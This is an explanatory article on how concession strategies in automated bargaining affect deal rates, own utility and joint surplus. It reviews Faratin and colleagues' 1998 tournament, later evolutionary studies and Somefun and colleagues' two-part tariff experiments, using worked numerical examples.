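# How concession strategies trade deal count against gains from trade in automated multi-issue negotiation

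## Deals, rounds and surplus: what is being measured

Automated negotiation is bargaining by software agents on behalf of people or firms. Typically two agents exchange proposals on issues such as price, quality and delivery until one accepts or the talks end without a deal. The running example in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) comes from British Telecom. An agent for the customer service division needs an outside firm to check a customer's credit, and the two sides bargain over the price of the check, its quality, its completion time and the penalty for breach of contract.

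A negotiating agent needs a concession rule that sets how much it gives up from one offer to the next. An agent that concedes quickly can usually expect to reach more deals, and to reach them sooner. The effect on the value of those deals is less obvious, and experiments since 1998 have produced different results, partly because they measure different things.

### Offers, packages and private preferences

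The usual procedure is the alternating offers protocol, in which two agents take turns making offers until one accepts, one leaves or time runs out. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) calls this protocol standard for two-party negotiations, and *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents it, with several weighted issues and a deadline, as the field's general model.

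Each matter the agents negotiate is an issue. A package is a proposal that sets a value for every issue, such as a bundle of goods and its price. Each agent knows which packages are possible but not how much the other agent, its counterpart, likes them. An agent that revealed its preferences would risk exploitation.

Most models describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every package a number. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, give the commonest form, a weighted sum:

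u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is the package, eᵢ scores the value ω sets for issue i, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. This form is easy to compute but leaves out interactions between issues, such as when a copier is worth more to a buyer who also gets the toner. An agent also has a reservation value, the worst terms it will accept, which in principle equals what it could get by walking away.

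### How agents give ground

An agent's aspiration level is the utility it currently demands from a package. Baarslag and colleagues describe the common design, in which the concession rule sets the aspiration level and the agent then looks for a package worth about that much to itself. The aspiration level also determines which offers the agent accepts. In the model of Faratin and colleagues, an agent accepts an incoming offer if it is worth more to it than the offer it was about to send.

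A time-dependent rule lowers the aspiration level according to elapsed time, whatever the counterpart does. Boulware agents hold out until the deadline is close and then drop towards their reservation value, while conceders drop early.

Under a tit-for-tat rule, an agent concedes in response to its counterpart's concessions. Faratin and colleagues' agents copy the change in each issue's value, in percentage or absolute terms. In *Negotiating over Bundles and Prices Using Aggregate Knowledge*, Somefun, Klos and La Poutré (2004) simulated a shop whose tit-for-tat customers measure how much the shop's new offer improves their own outcome, then concede a fraction of that improvement in return. The two measures can differ when several issues are open, because a change that greatly reduces the shop's gain may be worth little to the customer, and vice versa.

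### Gains from trade

When a buyer and a seller agree, the gains from trade, or surplus, are the buyer's valuation of what changes hands minus the seller's. If a bundle is worth 120 euros to the buyer and 80 to the seller, the gains are 40 euros. The buyer keeps 30 and the seller 10 at a price of 90, and the reverse at 110, but the total is still 40. The price affects how the two sides split the gains but not their size (Klos, Somefun and La Poutré, 2009, *Automated Interactive Sales Processes*), so the agents have to change the bundle to change the total.

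A deal is Pareto efficient if no change to it could help one side without hurting the other. Where the price can move freely, a deal is Pareto efficient exactly when it has the largest possible gains from trade, as Somefun and colleagues prove for their shop. Only an experimenter who knows both utility functions can check whether a deal is efficient, since each agent has access only to its own.

### Two issues, four weights

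A small example shows why the speed of concession might affect surplus. A buyer and a seller negotiate over two issues, each of which they can divide in any proportion. The buyer gives the first issue a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the seller's weights are the reverse. Points convert to money at the same rate for both sides, so their points can be added together. If they reach no deal, each side gets zero.

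Let x be the buyer's share of the first issue and y its share of the second. The buyer gets 0.8x + 0.2y and the seller gets 0.2(1 − x) + 0.8(1 − y), for a total of 1 + 0.6(x − y). Giving each side its preferred issue (x = 1, y = 0) yields the maximum, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Splitting both issues in half looks fair but yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, which is 0.6 less than the maximum. The worst package gives each side the issue it cares less about, for a total of 0.4.

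Now let both sides demand at least 0.7. All possible packages form a square with sides of length one, and those that satisfy both agents occupy a small corner of it around the best package, with an area of 1/48. If both demand only 0.5, the acceptable region grows to 3/16 of the square, nine times as large. (For a common demand d between 0.2 and 0.8 the area is (0.8 − d)²/0.48, so it grows with the square of the concession.)

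In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues describe bargaining as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each agent has a region of agreements it would accept, which can expand, contract or shift during the negotiation. Lower demands make the overlap between these regions easier to find, but they also let in packages with less total value. When both agents demand at least 0.7, any package they both accept is worth at least 1.4 in total, but when they demand only 0.5, the wasteful even split, worth 1.0, also becomes acceptable.

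A buyer that wants a utility of 0.5 can ask for half of every issue, which leaves the seller 0.5. It can also get 0.5 by asking for five-eighths of the first issue and none of the second, which leaves the seller 0.875. Pareto search means looking for packages that are better for the counterpart without lowering the agent's own aspiration level. An agent that is good at it could concede quickly and still lose little surplus, but the search is difficult because the buyer doesn't know the seller's weights.

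### Three ways to count surplus

Experimenters report at least three quantities that readers can easily confuse.

- **Surplus per deal** is the average total over the negotiations that ended in agreement.
- **Surplus per attempted negotiation** averages over all of them, with failures as zero. It equals surplus per deal multiplied by the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement.
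- **One agent's own share** is what that agent takes home, in points or as a fraction of the total.

An agent's own share can rise while the surplus falls. In the two-issue example, suppose the buyer gets all of the first issue and half of the second. The buyer's share rises from 0.8 under the best package to 0.9, but the seller's falls to 0.4 and the total to 1.3. If the agents can trade only the two issues, this deal is Pareto efficient, since any change that helps the seller hurts the buyer. If they can also pay each other, it is no longer efficient, because the buyer could return its half of the second issue for a payment of 0.2, leaving the buyer with 1.0 and the seller with 0.6.

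*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models negotiate against each other and against business students. It reports deal rates and measures the "total pie", which is both sides' combined utility above what they would get by walking away, separately from each side's share of it. In one scenario, a student sells a property to a language-model agent and only the price is open. The students captured 39.7% of the pie on average and the agent 60.3%. The agent bargained considerably more successfully, but this did not affect the surplus, because no price could have changed the total.

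Whether to count the failures matters just as much. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran about 120,000 negotiations between language-model agents that people had written instructions for, and scored how far each set of instructions stressed warmth towards the counterpart. Over all the negotiations with several issues, warmer agents created more value and earned more points for themselves. Among completed deals only, the effect on value creation was no longer significant and the warmer agents earned less than colder ones. Both results come from the same negotiations. The warm agents reached agreement more often, and that was where their advantage came from. (Warmth is not a concession rule, so the finding bears on the counting and not on how fast an agent should concede.)

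Faratin and colleagues ran into the same problem in 1998. They scored a failed negotiation as zero, but a deal struck exactly at an agent's reservation price also scores zero, so the average could not separate the two. They therefore also reported utility for completed deals alone. Given plenty of time, their Boulware agents closed markedly fewer deals than the others but gained very high utility from those they closed. When failures were counted, agents that conceded at a steady pace scored highest. These figures measure an agent's own utility, by far the most common measure in the field according to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020). Own utility is useful for choosing an agent to represent you, but it is a poor guide to how much value two agents left unclaimed.

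Percentages need care because authors calculate them differently. Zhu and colleagues divide the surplus by the maximum the scenario allows, while Somefun and colleagues relate it to the difference between the highest and lowest attainable gains. In the two-issue example, the even split earns 62.5% of the maximum but is only halfway between the worst package and the best.

### What an extra round costs

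If delay carried no penalty, both agents could keep their demands at 0.7, try packages until they found one of the few that met both demands, and do better than agents that settled for 0.5. But delay does carry a penalty, which modellers can represent in several ways. They can set a deadline after which both sides get only their walk-away value, or tax every message, as Faratin and colleagues did. They can also shrink the value of a deal by a constant factor δ each round, or add a break-off risk, which is the chance in each round that the negotiation ends without a deal for outside reasons. Baarslag and colleagues point out that the last two are equivalent in terms of utility, so a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance per round that the counterpart walks away.

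To see the effect of a 1 per cent risk of breakdown per round, suppose that in each round of the two-issue example a package comes up at random. The agents accept it if it meets both demands. Otherwise, the talks continue to the next round with probability 0.99.

| | Both demand 0.7 | Both demand 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages acceptable to both | 1/48 | 3/16 |
| Average surplus per deal | 1.51 | 1.33 |
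| Deal rate | 68% | 96% |
| Average rounds, deals only | 33 | 5 |
| Surplus per attempted negotiation | 1.03 | 1.27 |

The softer pair does better overall, although the tougher pair makes better deals. Their overall results are equal when the risk of break-off is about 0.33% per round, and below that the tougher pair does better on both measures. Deducting points for each round has a similar effect. With no break-off risk, a joint deduction of just over 0.004 points per round would cancel the advantage of demanding 0.7.

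Real agents choose what to propose instead of drawing packages at random, respond to each other, and lower their demands as the talks go on, so the exact break-even point means little outside the example. But the ranking of two concession rules can still flip with a parameter that the experimenter picked, often for convenience. Somefun and colleagues use exactly 1%, explaining that they needed a stopping condition because they had not modelled the bargainers' impatience. A realistic figure is also hard to determine. Human negotiators may exchange as few as ten offers, while software agents can exchange thousands in under a minute, according to Baarslag and colleagues. For agents that fast, one more round could have almost no downside unless computing or bandwidth is scarce.

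Rounds to agreement can be counted only when a negotiation succeeds, so Somefun and colleagues, for example, average the rounds over completed deals. This makes slow bargainers look faster than they are. In the example, the pair demanding 0.7 would need 48 rounds on average if nothing interrupted them. With the 1% risk of interruption, the average over completed deals drops to 33, because many of the longest searches break off and are not counted. Vente and colleagues also note that time to agreement does not measure the quality of the agreement.

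Lower demands therefore allow deals that leave some surplus unrealized, while higher demands prolong a search that may end without a deal. The experiments and models below differ in which of these two effects they include. In the 1998 tournament, the agents negotiate only over price, so any deal between a given pair has the same surplus in money, and a concession rule can change only whether they agree, how soon, and who gets the larger share. Where agents bargain over a two-part tariff (a fixed fee plus a charge per unit), every negotiation ends in a deal, so holding out never prevents one. The bundle shop has both effects, because some bundles create far more surplus than others and every round spent looking for them carries the 1% risk.

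## A 1998 tournament of concession rules over price

Faratin and colleagues wanted to know which concession rule serves an agent best. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings had already set out the model in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, along with first proofs about when such negotiations converge. But how well a rule does depends on both agents' deadlines, price ranges and opening offers, and on the other agent's rule, which is too much for a proof to cover. So Faratin and colleagues tested the rules against each other in negotiations over a single issue, the price of a service.

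### Rules that follow the clock

A time-dependent agent needs a deadline, tmax, and a range for the issue. A buyer's range runs from a low price it would like to pay (min) up to its reservation value (max). If α(t) is the fraction of the range that it has given up by time t, its offer is

min + α(t) × (max − min)

A seller starts at the top of its own range and comes down, so it asks for min + (1 − α(t)) × (max − min). For both of them α begins at a constant κ, which fixes the opening offer, and reaches 1 at the deadline, when the agent offers its reservation value. In between it follows one of two curves:

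- polynomial: α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/tmax)^(1/β)
- exponential: α(t) = e^((1 − t/tmax)^β × ln κ)

The parameter β sets the shape of the curve. Values below 1 produce a Boulware agent, and values above 1 produce a conceder. A polynomial with β = 1 is a straight line. Suppose a buyer has a range of 10 to 30 euros, a deadline of 20 clock ticks and κ = 0.1. Its opening offer is 12 euros.

| Tick | Boulware, exponential (β = 0.2) | Boulware, polynomial (β = 0.2) | Linear (β = 1) | Conceder, polynomial (β = 5) |
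|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 5 | 12.27 | 12.02 | 16.50 | 25.64 |
| 10 | 12.69 | 12.56 | 21.00 | 27.67 |
| 15 | 13.49 | 16.27 | 25.50 | 28.99 |
| 18 | 14.68 | 22.63 | 28.20 | 29.62 |
| 20 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

The conceder has given up most of its range after a quarter of the time. The exponential Boulware agent still offers 15.65 on tick 19, then nearly doubles its offer in one step. Faratin and colleagues used the exponential curve for their Boulware agents because it produces slower concessions than the polynomial curve, which they used for the linear agents and the conceders.

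A second family of rules replaces the clock with some other resource that runs down:

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)e^(−resource(t))

In the tournament, the resource was μ divided by the number of messages so far, where μ is how long the agent considers it reasonable to negotiate with one counterpart. An agent with μ = 20 has moved 14% of the way from its opening offer to its limit after ten messages and 72% after sixty. It never fully reaches its limit, and the formula does not take the deadline into account.

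### Rules that follow the counterpart

Write x for the agent's own last offer and y₁, y₂, …, yₖ for the counterpart's offers so far, with yₖ the latest. The tit-for-tat rules are then:

- relative: next offer = x × yₖ₋δ / yₖ₋δ₊₁
- random absolute: next offer = x + (yₖ₋δ − yₖ₋δ₊₁) ± R(M)
- averaged: next offer = x × yₖ₋γ / yₖ

The agent keeps every resulting offer within its own price range. The number δ sets how far back the agent looks, and with δ = 1 it responds to the counterpart's latest move. R(M) is a random whole number no larger than M, and its sign depends on whether the agent is buying or selling. The random term is meant to get the agents moving again when they are stuck. Despite its name, the averaged rule responds to the total change over a window of γ moves. With γ = 1 it is the same as the relative rule. None of these rules works until the counterpart has made enough offers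 to copy, so the agent starts with a polynomial time-dependent rule.

Copying percentages favours whichever side is quoting the smaller numbers, which over price is the buyer. Suppose the seller comes down from 40 to 36. A buyer at 12 using the relative rule multiplies its offer by 40/36 and goes up to 13.33, so it gives 1.33 in return for 4. If the buyer instead moves first, from 12 to 13.33, a seller at 40 using the same rule drops to 36 and gives 4 in return for 1.33. An agent that copies absolute amounts avoids this bias. With price as the only issue, copying the change in the offer also amounts to copying the change in one's own gain. Bahrammirzaee, Chohra and Madani (2013), in *An Adaptive Approach for Decision Making Tactics in Automated Negotiation*, later reworked the percentage formula to make percentage-copying agents more prudent when they know little about the other side.

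### The set-up

The tournament had nine groups of rules in three families: three time-dependent groups (Boulware, linear and conceder), three resource-dependent groups with different values of μ, and three kinds of tit-for-tat. Faratin and colleagues took the same number from each family so that none would dominate the population. They tested only pure rules, although the model also lets an agent blend several rules and change their weights during a negotiation.

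They then generated 200 random environments for each of the main experiments. Each environment had a price range, a deadline and an opening constant κ for each side. The two price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible and any failure came from the way the agents conceded. In every environment, each group played buyer against each group as seller, giving 81 pairings and 16,200 negotiations per experiment. Deadlines were long in one experiment and short in another (the paper's illustrations use 60 and 10 ticks), and the two sides usually had different deadlines.

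An agent's score was the distance between the agreed price and its reservation value, as a fraction of its range, or zero without a deal. Both agents also faced the same tax on messages, equal to tanh(T × number of messages), with the rate T drawn at random. This function grows almost in proportion to the number of messages at first and levels off at 1. Since the best possible deal is also worth 1, a long enough negotiation can cancel an agent's entire gain. The tournament also used a control in which both sides truthfully reveal their limits and split the overlap equally.

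In the first run with long deadlines, buyers did better than sellers under every rule, although nothing in the design was meant to favour them. Faratin and colleagues suspected the percentage-copying agents, and most of the difference disappeared when they replaced all the tit-for-tat groups with extra Boulware variants. The remaining difference affected only the fast conceders. They traced it to the buyer always making the first offer, a detail of the procedure that can easily be mistaken for a property of a concession rule, and eliminated it by picking the first bidder at random. For the remaining experiments, they put the tit-for-tat agents back in and kept the random start.

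### Few good deals or many poor ones

Faratin and colleagues had expected Boulware agents to score highest when there was plenty of time, but these agents ranked below the middle. Agents that conceded at a roughly even pace scored highest. These were the linear agents and the two resource-dependent groups with larger μ, which approach their limits almost in a straight line. Tit-for-tat agents followed closely, then Boulware agents, and last the conceders together with the resource-dependent group that had the smallest μ. Boulware agents scored lower because they closed few deals, although those deals were good. Conceders closed many deals, but at prices close to their own limits.

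An example using the formulas shows how this happens. The buyer has the same range as before, 10 to 30, but its deadline is now 50 ticks. The seller has a range of 20 to 40 and a deadline of 60 ticks, so any price between 20 and 30 suits both. The Boulware agents use the exponential curve, κ is 0.1 for every agent, and the buyer starts. The table gives the agreed price and the tick on which the agents settle.

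| | Boulware seller | Linear seller | Conceder seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boulware buyer** | no deal | 23.30 (tick 50) | 20.71 (tick 50) |
| **Linear buyer** | no deal | 26.30 (tick 40) | 22.44 (tick 30) |
| **Conceder buyer** | no deal | 28.46 (tick 33) | 25.18 (tick 12) |

The Boulware buyer does very well against a seller that lowers its price in time. It holds out until its deadline, when the linear seller is asking for only 23.30 and the conceder for 20.71, and then accepts. The Boulware seller makes no deal. It is still asking for 36.12 on tick 49, and the buyer leaves after making its last offer of 30 on tick 50. The seller would have dropped to 20 on tick 60. When deadlines differ and neither side knows the other's, an agent that waits until its final moment to concede often does so after the other side has left.

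If each rule takes both roles, it plays six negotiations:

| | Deals | Own gain per deal | Own gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 2 of 6 | 7.99 | 2.66 |
| Linear | 5 of 6 | 5.87 | 4.89 |
| Conceder | 5 of 6 | 2.94 | 2.45 |

The order in this invented environment matches the one Faratin and colleagues found over their 200 environments, though a single environment can't establish averages. They also tried Boulware variants with larger β, which did better the closer they came to linear. They interpret this to mean that a limited band of concession speeds works well, and that their original Boulware agents, which hardly moved, fell outside it.

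The linear types even beat the control, in which both sides get half the overlap. Since the price only divides the surplus, the agents that beat the control did so at the expense of the conceders. Every failed negotiation left both sides below the control. Faratin and colleagues correctly describe the control as Pareto optimal, but so is every other price within the overlap. The midpoint differs from those prices in that it divides the surplus equally.

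### Less time, and a price on talking

With short deadlines, conceders ranked above Boulware agents, reversing the earlier order, and linear agents still scored highest. Most groups closed fewer deals and scored lower than before, but conceders lost only a few deals and their scores rose relative to the rest.

This reversal is partly due to the other agents in the population. A time-dependent agent fits its whole concession curve into the time available. Resource-dependent agents cannot do that, because they count messages and ignore the deadline. In the long negotiations, those with larger μ appeared to concede at a sensible, linear rate. In the short ones, they had barely begun to concede when time ran out, so every agent that met them lost deals. A "linear" rule may therefore be linear only over a certain number of messages.

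The tit-for-tat agents were the least affected. They ranked about third with short deadlines and about fourth with long ones. Faratin and colleagues recommend them as a robust second choice after linear rules, but observe that an imitator can at most equal the best of the other rules. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (2012), an analysis of the 2011 international competition for negotiating agents, similarly reports that the most adaptive strategies held up well against different opponents but did not necessarily win.

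Even when there was plenty of time, the message tax reversed the ranking of the same two rules, putting the Boulware agents below the conceders. Boulware agents exchanged the most messages and conceders the fewest. The Boulware agents' good deals come late, and their many failed negotiations run to a deadline and still incur the full tax. In the worked example, the Boulware agents exchange about 52 messages per negotiation, counting the final acceptance or rejection, and the conceders about 33. Boulware's lead over the conceders is only 0.22 euros, so a flat charge of just over one cent per message eliminates it. The linear agents would still be well ahead of both.

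The importance of this result depends on how much each message reduces an agent's gains in practice. Faratin and colleagues drew the tax rate at random from a range they had chosen, and apart from the two extremes, the rules had similar scores after tax. The result therefore shows that very slow bargaining is a bad idea when messages are heavily taxed, but it gives little basis for choosing among the rules in between.

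### The opening offer

The last experiment varied κ, the share of its range that an agent gives up in its first offer. The two sides had equal, fairly long deadlines, and the buyer always opened low. The seller opened either near the top of its range or near its reservation value.

Sellers that opened high earned more on average but needed many rounds to reach agreement. When sellers opened near their limit, the buyer could often accept their first offers, so the agents settled quickly at low prices. How a Boulware agent behaves depends on κ. With a small κ, it makes an ambitious demand, holds to it, and gives way at the deadline. With a large κ, it opens close to its limit and has almost nothing left to concede, which is nearer to a fair take-it-or-leave-it offer. (Faratin and colleagues mention in a footnote that Boulware bargaining presumes a narrow range, so that the last offer is not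 very different from the first.) In the experiment, Boulware agents with a small κ closed fewer deals than agents using the other rules, but at high utility, while those with a large κ closed almost as many as any other agents, at lower utility.

In the example, the Boulware seller with κ = 0.1 opens at 38 and reaches no deal with any of the three buyers. With κ = 0.9 it opens at 22 and reaches a deal with all three, at prices between 21.45 and 21.98, but it gains less than 2 of the 10 euros available in each deal.

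One of Faratin and colleagues' main conclusions from this is that the initial offer regulates a trade-off between the number of deals and the utility gained. An agent's designer can therefore adjust this trade-off without changing β. We can also infer rather little about a Boulware agent's deal rate without knowing its initial offer.

### What was at stake in each deal

The utility in this trade-off is the agent's own. When the agents negotiate only the price, the surplus in the worked example is 10 euros whether they settle at 20.71 or 28.46, on tick 12 or tick 50. A conceder that sells at 20.71 gets only 0.71 euros of that surplus for its owner, and the buyer gets the other 9.29.

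Apart from message costs, these agents waste surplus only when they fail to agree. Three of the nine pairings in the example fail, so the agents realise 60 of the 90 euros on offer. If conceders replaced the Boulware agents, the pairings would realise all 90. Judged by joint surplus, the rules in the tournament would rank by how many deals they close, and fast concession would have no drawback. So the 1998 results can't be evidence that quick agreement leaves surplus unclaimed, but they are good evidence that an agent that concedes quickly reduces its own gain.

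The model allows several issues, but each rule sets the value of one issue at a time, and the formulas ignore the weights an agent attaches to the issues. An agent that follows such a rule on every issue concedes on each along a separately fixed curve. It has no particular reason to hold firm on what it values and give way on what its counterpart values. The model's designers, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, knew this was missing, and in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations* (2002) they presented a separate strategy for trading issues off against each other. A contest over price alone could not have tested that strategy.

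### The counterpart disappears in the average

The other limitation is that Faratin and colleagues report each rule's score as an average over all the opponents it met. In the worked example, the linear agent's 4.89 averages results that range from 0 against the Boulware seller to 8.46 against the conceder buyer. A different mix of opponents would change the average and possibly the ranking. The tournament used nine groups of equal size, and there is no reason to expect the same mix in a real market. Faratin and colleagues recognized this problem. They predicted that a society made up entirely of Boulware agents would behave very differently from one that also contained imitators, and they planned to examine the pairings one by one.

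Matos, Sierra and Jennings, in *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*, did publish results by pairing, although from a different experiment. They had 100 buyers and 100 sellers bargain over three issues. All the buyers used one family of rules and all the sellers used one family, and a genetic algorithm adjusted the parameters over successive generations, keeping and recombining the more successful agents. An agent's score was its utility minus what it would have got from a deal equally good for both sides, minus a charge for every message. Zero therefore means doing as well as in the even deal without paying for any messages. These are some of the buyers' average scores in the final generation, with long deadlines:

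| Buyers' rule | Against Boulware sellers | Against conceder sellers | Mean over all six seller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | −1.04 | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Conceder | −0.93 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Relative tit-for-tat | −0.98 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Resource-dependent | −0.91 | 0.14 | −0.36 |

Within either of the first two columns, the buyers' choice of rule changes the result by at most 0.2. Meeting conceders instead of Boulware sellers changes it by about a whole point, whichever rule the buyers use. Some of that difference must come from the message charge, since talks with a Boulware agent take longer. Even so, the mean in the last column doesn't describe any situation a buyer would actually face.

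The pairings also show that an agent can outscore its counterpart and still do poorly for itself. With short deadlines, Boulware buyers scored −0.19 against conceder sellers, who scored −0.53. Boulware agents outscored their counterparts surprisingly often, yet they had the worst average of any family because they closed so few deals. Matos and colleagues note that this lowered their opponents' scores too.

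The opponent also influenced which version of a rule survived. Conceders that faced Boulware or resource-dependent agents evolved towards smaller β, which made them less conciliatory. Resource-dependent agents evolved towards larger μ, a harder line that let them exploit softer opponents. In short negotiations, tit-for-tat agents evolved to look so far back that they usually had nothing to copy yet, so an agent might never imitate its opponent. They used their default time-dependent rule instead, which was fairly tough for a short negotiation, and did better as a result.

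When Matos and colleagues let agents blend the six rules, the weights settled at nearly equal values of about 0.17 each. Buyers with such a blend scored −0.26 with short deadlines and −0.27 with long ones, whereas pure conceders scored −0.26 and −0.41, so blending made the buyers' results depend less on the deadline. Like the earlier scores, these compare one side's utility with that of an even deal. Although the agents now bargained over three issues, the experiment does not show how much joint surplus any pair of rules failed to capture.

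## Bargaining over a two-part tariff when every negotiation ends in a deal

Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré (2006), in *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation*, measured how much surplus is lost under different concession rules when a seller and a customer bargain over two issues. They gave the customer a budget large enough that every negotiation ended in a deal, so any loss had to come from the terms agreed.

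### Why two prices leave room for mutual gain

The two issues are a two-part tariff's fixed fee and its price per unit. Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm give gym memberships and mobile data plans as examples. Somefun and colleagues had in mind online services such as news sites, where supplying one more article costs the seller almost nothing.

Both issues are prices, and a price normally divides the surplus without changing it. A two-part tariff can do more if the two sides expect different amounts of use. The customer expects to read a fixed number of articles, r, and wants the lowest total bill. The seller wants the highest expected revenue, and assumes that customers read less when each article costs more. With F for the fee and p for the price per article, their utilities are:

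- customer: budget − (F + p × r)
- seller: F + p × (20 − a × p)

Each run drew r at random between 1 and 20, and a between 0.03 and 0.07.

Suppose r is 10, a is 0.05, and amounts are in cents. With a flat fee, the customer pays the seller 2,500. Now replace it with a fee of 1,000 plus 100 per article. The seller expects to sell 15 articles at that price, so it still expects to receive 2,500. The customer expects to read only 10 and to pay 2,000. By their own forecasts, the customer is 500 cents better off and the seller is no worse off.

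Whatever the fee, the efficient price per article is (20 − r)/(2a), which is 100 here. At any other price p, the customer could have saved a × (p − 100)² cents at no expected loss to the seller.

These gains are only forecasts. If the customer does read 10 articles, the seller receives 2,000, 500 less than it would have received from the flat fee. The tariff is like a bet on how much the customer will read, which both sides expect to win. "Efficient" here therefore means efficient according to what the agents expect when they sign.

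### Choosing a utility level, then a tariff

Somefun and colleagues keep an agent's concession rule, which sets the utility level to demand, separate from its Pareto search, which picks a tariff at that level. Tariffs worth the same to an agent form a curve on a graph of fee against price per article. When the agent concedes, it moves to a different curve, and the search picks a tariff on that curve.

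Their basic search is the orthogonal method, in which the agent proposes the tariff on its own indifference curve that is closest, by straight-line distance, to the counterpart's last offer. The agent does not need to know the counterpart's preferences. The earlier trade-off strategy of Faratin and colleagues follows the same principle. Among packages the agent values equally, it chooses the one most similar to the counterpart's offer, but it handles only weighted-sum utilities.

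If neither side concedes and their preferences are convex, successive offers under the orthogonal method never move further apart, but they may approach each other very slowly. In the example, suppose the seller demands 2,500 and the customer refuses to pay more than 1,900 in total. The seller opens with a fee of 1,780 and a price of 40 per article, which would cost the customer 2,180. The closest tariff that the customer would accept has a fee of 1,777 and a price of 12.3. The seller then finds the tariff on its own curve closest to that one, which has a fee of 1,779 and a price of 40.06.

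A full exchange has moved the seller's price by 0.06 cents towards the efficient 100. After five exchanges the price would be about 40.3 cents. It moves so little partly because straight-line distance treats a cent on the fee and a cent on every article as equally large changes. If the agents counted the fee in units of 13 cents, the same exchange would move the price by 2.4 cents.

To speed up the search, Somefun and colleagues added a derivative follower, which keeps adjusting a price in one direction while results improve and reverses when they get worse. They took a version with a variable step size from van Bragt, Somefun and colleagues (2002), in *An algorithm for on-line price discrimination*, who had built it to help firms adjust prices without information about individual customers. A seller that uses the combined method makes each offer as follows:

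1. It finds the tariffs on its current curve that lie closest to the customer's last two offers.
2. It compares the distances. If the latest offer is further from the curve than the one before, the seller reverses its search direction.
3. It shrinks the step after a reversal and holds off enlarging it for a few rounds. Otherwise it enlarges the step.
4. It takes the tariff closest to the customer's latest offer, changes the price per article by one step, and adjusts the fee so that the tariff is still worth the utility it demands.

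The table continues the example with an initial step of 10 cents. The step grows by half each time the seller keeps moving in the same direction and halves each time the seller changes direction. These step sizes are invented. Every offer is worth 2,500 to the seller.

| Seller's offer | Fee | Price per article | Cost to the customer | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 40.0 | 2,180 | 180 |
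| 2 | 1,624 | 50.1 | 2,125 | 125 |
| 3 | 1,410 | 65.1 | 2,061 | 61 |
| 4 | 1,131 | 87.6 | 2,008 | 8 |
| 5 | 809 | 121.4 | 2,023 | 23 |
| 6 | 956 | 104.5 | 2,001 | 1 |

The fifth offer overshoots. The customer's reply is further away than its previous one, so the seller turns back. The sixth offer is almost efficient, but there is still no deal because the customer will pay only 1,900. The search has made the seller's offer 179 cents better for the customer without any concession, but they can't agree until someone concedes about 100.

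### Four ways for the customer to concede

In the experiments, the seller lowered the utility it demanded by the same amount every round, whatever the customer did. The customer followed one of four rules:

- **Hardhead:** it never concedes.
- **Fixed:** it concedes 20, 40 or 80 units of utility every round.
- **Fraction:** it concedes 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the gap between the utility it demands and the utility of the seller's last offer.
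- **Tit-for-tat:** it concedes as much as the seller's new offer improves on the previous one, measured in the customer's own utility. If the new offer is worse, it concedes nothing.

Under the fraction rule, concessions shrink as the two sides approach each other. A customer that concedes 10% of the gap gives up 28 cents when the gap is 280 cents, but only 2 cents when it is 20.

The tit-for-tat customer can't tell whether an offer improved because the seller conceded or because the seller found a better tariff at the same utility level. In the table above, the second offer saves the customer 55 cents although the seller still demands 2,500, and the customer would concede 55 cents in response. By the fourth offer, it would have conceded 172 cents and would accept, although the seller had never lowered its demand. The customer would still pay less than under the opening offer, but it would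 have matched savings from the seller's search as if they were concessions.

### What faster concession wasted

Somefun and colleagues measured inefficiency as the most the customer could still have gained with the seller's utility held constant, which is the "wasted" column in the example. (Distance from the set of Pareto-efficient deals is still a common measure, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*.) The team compared several search methods, including a random search in which both sides propose any tariff on their current curve. The table gives the average waste over 5,000 negotiations per cell, with standard deviations.

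| Customer's rule | Customer orthogonal, seller with derivative follower | Both random | Both with derivative follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardhead | 3.64 ± 8.75 | 18.81 ± 26.86 | 19.98 ± 23.92 |
| Fixed, 20 | 14.15 ± 19.91 | 27.61 ± 37.10 | 48.04 ± 92.28 |
| Fixed, 40 | 22.77 ± 28.71 | 34.40 ± 45.38 | 70.25 ± 144.92 |
| Fixed, 80 | 35.22 ± 45.42 | 44.53 ± 59.61 | 72.30 ± 137.69 |
| Fraction, 2.5% | 7.27 ± 14.98 | 25.57 ± 34.89 | 20.91 ± 37.15 |
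| Fraction, 5% | 8.33 ± 15.64 | 29.99 ± 41.11 | 21.67 ± 41.52 |
| Fraction, 10% | 17.80 ± 44.28 | 36.00 ± 50.09 | 36.90 ± 65.16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20.73 ± 26.59 | 35.91 ± 47.59 | 34.52 ± 50.04 |

Within each family of rules, a customer that concedes faster reaches less efficient deals, whichever search the agents use. With the best search, raising the customer's concession from zero to 80 units a round multiplies the average waste by almost ten. The average waste under tit-for-tat falls between the levels for fixed concessions of 20 and 40 units.

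The standard deviations are larger than the averages. Since waste can't be negative, many deals must have been close to efficient while a minority were much worse. The averages are still fairly precise because each is based on 5,000 runs, and in the first two columns their standard errors are all below one unit.

The better search reduces waste under every concession rule, but by a smaller factor when the customer concedes more. It wastes about a fifth as much as random search against a hardhead customer, and about four-fifths as much against a customer conceding 80 a round. An agent's search therefore can't be judged separately from its concessions, as Gerding (2004) also points out in *Autonomous Agents in Bargaining Games*.

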